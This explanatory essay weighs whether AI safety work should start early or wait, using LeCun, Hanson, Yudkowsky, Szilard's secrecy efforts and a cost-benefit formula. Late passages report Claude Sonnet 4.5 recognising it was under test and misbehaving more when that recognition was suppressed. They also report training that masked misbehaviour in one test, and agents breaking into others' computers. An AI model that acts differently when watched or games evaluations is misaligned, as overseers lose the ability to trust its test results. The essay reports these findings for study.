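TechSpot reports that Yann LeCun compared AI safety to making turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had invented them. He expects people to make AI safe the way they made cars and aeroplanes safe, by refining it repeatedly.

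The history of jet airliners partly supports him. The first, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators found the cause by putting a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure inside it until the metal cracked. Nobody could have run this test in 1930, because no jet airliner had been built.

But Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer, had applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, so a design did exist in the year LeCun chose. The Comets failed because of metal fatigue, in which repeated strain gradually cracks a part. Engineers had studied it since the nineteenth century, when it was breaking railway axles. Someone in 1930 could have made future jets safer by working on fatigue, without knowing how a jet engine works. The two crashes also killed 56 people and left others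 able to learn from them, whereas human extinction would leave no one to learn.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a fuller case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, with many competing suppliers and gradual improvement. If a taxi company's AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But people already deal with managers and generals who turn against their owners or governments, and rival companies and armies limit what any one of them can do. Liability insurance could compensate any bystanders who were harmed.

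Hanson argues that people have usually controlled a system by knowing in detail how it works, and that they will have this knowledge of AI only later. Until then, they could invest the money they would have spent on research. At 5% interest, $1 million grows to $4.3 million in 30 years, so researchers who waited that long could do over four times as much work, with better information. If the danger were only five years away, the money would grow to just $1.3 million. Hanson's argument therefore depends on general AI being far off, or at least arriving gradually.

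Hanson thinks early work would make sense if progress were unusually "lumpy", so that a few big discoveries could put one AI far ahead of its rivals. He sees little sign of this in the history of technology. Recent events partly support him. OpenAI jumped ahead on the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026, but by December a model from Anthropic had scored higher in the standard setup. But competition is less reassuring if the rival systems share the same faults, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people. Hanson's demand for detail has also become easier to meet, because researchers can now study agents that do real work and sometimes break into other people's computers.

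Laws made too early also have drawbacks. Gizmodo reports that LeCun compared regulating AI in 2023 to hindering the early internet. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the industry leaders calling for rules on future rogue AI had proposed ones that would strengthen their own position. They thought a "rogue human" using AI would probably become dangerous much sooner than a rogue AI, and they doubted that a society which neglects the present harms of AI would deal well with future ones.

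Early rules can also measure the wrong thing. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A rule based on training compute would treat GPT-5.6 Sol the same with and without the Schema harness, even though the harness greatly raised its scores without further training.

### Waiting for a sign

Yudkowsky argued against waiting in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but people can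 leave when it rings without fear of looking foolish. He predicts that there will be no such alarm for general AI, because people will be able to explain away every sign until someone has built it.

Experts may not see general AI coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they achieved it two years later. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that general AI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, tentatively. He concluded that most confident statements about the distant future of AI are not based on any model of how the field will progress.

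He also asks people who want to wait what they are waiting for. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says that if aliens were due to land in 30 years, nobody would put off preparing unless they had a timetable of what to do and when. People who want to postpone safety work until they understand AI better will probably want to postpone it again next year.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to someone who would wait indefinitely, but people can also say in advance what would make them stop waiting. LeCun has asked for a design that could learn as well as a cat, and Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But Anthropic and METR disagree about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed that threshold, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

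The lack of a clear warning before advanced AI arrives doesn't show that any useful work can be done beforehand. Yudkowsky cites several lists of research problems that people could already work on in 2017. He suggests that anyone who means to start later should spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they can think of, and publish it. This would take little time and help show whether useful early work is possible.

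### When does early work pay?

A simple formula brings these arguments together. Starting now is better than waiting if

p × L × (e_early − e_late) > C

- p is the chance of a disaster if nobody does anything to prevent it.
- L is the loss that the disaster would cause.
- e_early is the share of the risk that people would remove by starting now, and e_late is the share they would remove by starting later.
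- C is the extra cost of starting now.

Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion. Let L be $1,000 trillion, or between eight and nine years of the world's economic output. This is a low estimate of the loss from human extinction, so it favours waiting.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Extra share of risk removed by starting early | Benefit of starting early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 percentage point | $1 trillion | Start now |
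| 1% | 1 percentage point | $100 billion | Start now |
| 0.1% | 1 percentage point | $10 billion | Equal |
| 0.01% | 1 percentage point | $1 billion | Wait |
| 10% | None | $0 | Wait |
| 10% | −1 percentage point | −$1 trillion | Wait |

Price's rule follows from the formula. If the loss doubles, a chance half as large is enough to justify the same precaution.

The lack of a theory does not make p zero. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that there is no danger, but allows a 10% chance that the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament was right to put the risk of extinction at 3%. Her estimate of the risk should then be 10% × 3%, or 0.3%. If early work removes an extra 1% of this risk, it is worth $30 billion to her, three times what it costs. To justify waiting because p is low, she would have to be about 97% sure that there is no danger, and she can hardly be that sure about something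 she says nobody understands.

But she may doubt the research just as much. If she also thinks starting early has only a 10% chance of removing the extra percentage point and otherwise achieves nothing, the benefit falls to $3 billion and she should wait. The last row of the table covers early work that makes things worse, for example by giving people false confidence. In that case, a higher p is a stronger reason to wait.

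The answer also depends on the kind of action. With p at 1%, the $10 billion programme has to remove only an extra 0.1 percentage points of the risk to pay for itself. A law that cost the world economy $1 trillion would have to remove an extra 10 percentage points. Someone could therefore consistently support safety research now and still think expensive laws are premature.

Nobody knows the true values, and estimates of p are especially unreliable. But LeCun, Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about whether people can achieve anything by starting early, and history provides some evidence on that.

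### What Leo Szilard achieved

Leo Szilard is the usual example of a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked the researcher Katja Grace to check whether the story is true, and MIRI's *New report* summarises what she found in 2015.

Szilard's first attempt was his secret patent of 1934. He warned the British government that a chain reaction might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Grace concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that there was no good reason at the time to think the idea would work, and called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

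In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late" (quoted in Weart 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his nuclear chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind.

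After the discovery of fission, Szilard took his worries to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming the chain reaction would happen and taking every precaution.

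Fermi was conservative about what to believe, while Szilard was conservative about what to do. They could have agreed on 10% and still disagreed about secrecy, because they differed over how to weigh a German bomb against the harm that secrecy does to science. The two attitudes are also compatible, since someone can think her house probably won't burn down and still insure it.

Szilard's campaign for secrecy began badly. In early February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to keep their results secret, and said he would cable if they decided to. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot-Curie's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard's group then proposed that journals record when each paper arrived but delay printing it, so that nobody would lose credit for a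 discovery. Leading physicists in America and Britain agreed, and Niels Bohr did too, although he doubted it would work.

Joliot-Curie replied that the plan was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. That work was harmless. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later and started a project immediately afterwards.

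Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but the head of the physics department eventually told Fermi to keep it secret. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement could have saved German scientists from their mistake about graphite. Szilard also persuaded a physicist at Princeton to hold back a paper that suggested how to produce plutonium. That summer a committee of scientists began screening all American papers on fission before publication.

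Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The famous letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard drafted for Einstein led to a committee that did little, and Wellerstein attributes the real start of the bomb programme to a British report two years later.

On this evidence, what Szilard did before the discovery of fission had almost no direct effect, which supports LeCun and Hanson. His early thinking may still have been useful later. Nobody needed him to think of a chain reaction, because other physicists quickly did so once they heard about fission. But he was the one who had been thinking about secrecy for years, and the 1939 plan was close to the one he had proposed in 1935. If he had waited for proof that a bomb was possible, the results on graphite and plutonium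 would probably have been published.

### Has early AI safety research achieved anything?

Safety research can produce useful techniques years before the systems that need them, contrary to what Michael Littman's comparison with designing airbags before cars suggests. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements, partly to make future systems safer. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short video clips looked more like one. In 2022 OpenAI used a version of the method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. But the method also made language models much more useful, which attracted money to AI and probably brought more powerful systems closer. Its overall effect on the risk is therefore hard to judge.

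In May 2026 Anthropic described experiments on older versions of its model Claude. Researchers trained the model directly on situations like those in a safety test. It then misbehaved less often in that test but did no better in separate checks that the training had not covered. The researchers called this kind of training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. Early work of this kind could therefore make things worse.

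Other training worked better. The researchers taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others and trained it on stories about AI systems that behave well, and these lessons carried over to situations very unlike the training. Training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in one test to about zero. In December, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

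Researchers also have to find out whether a good result is real. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour. The model scored 0% for misbehaviour, but it had detected that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the network linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. They could do this only because others had worked for years, without a theory of intelligence, on ways to study the inside of a network. Nanda says that findings like this led his team to concentrate on practical problems.

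These results suggest that researchers can do useful safety work without a theory of intelligence. They have reduced bad behaviour in existing models and caught a misleading test result. But most of these experiments needed a working language model, as Hanson would expect, so they are better evidence for starting in 2026 than for having started in 1990. They also can't show how much such work will reduce the risk from more capable systems. A method that fails outside narrow contexts in today's models may fail in the unfamiliar situations where a powerful system could do the most harm.

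### Making policy on thin evidence

Governments can't put off every decision until researchers have settled these questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises what scientists know about the abilities and risks of AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser.

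Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks, and about what reduces them, arrives slowly. Governments that act early may hold back innovation or become stuck with measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late. The law firm Wiggin notes in its summary that recommending particular policies was outside the group's remit.

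Leaving that choice to governments was reasonable, because it depends partly on how much people value safety, growth and freedom, and scientists have no special authority on that. But acting needlessly and waiting too long are not always equally bad. A parliament can repeal a useless law, although companies that benefit from it may resist, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. Some measures also carry little risk of either mistake. Lazar and colleagues, who do not think extinction should be a global priority, still want institutions that reduce the present harms of AI and can adapt to new ones.

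Governments can also act to get better evidence. They could require companies to show government experts, in confidence, the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment. This would cost far less than stopping development, and the experts could use the evidence to decide whether stricter rules are needed.
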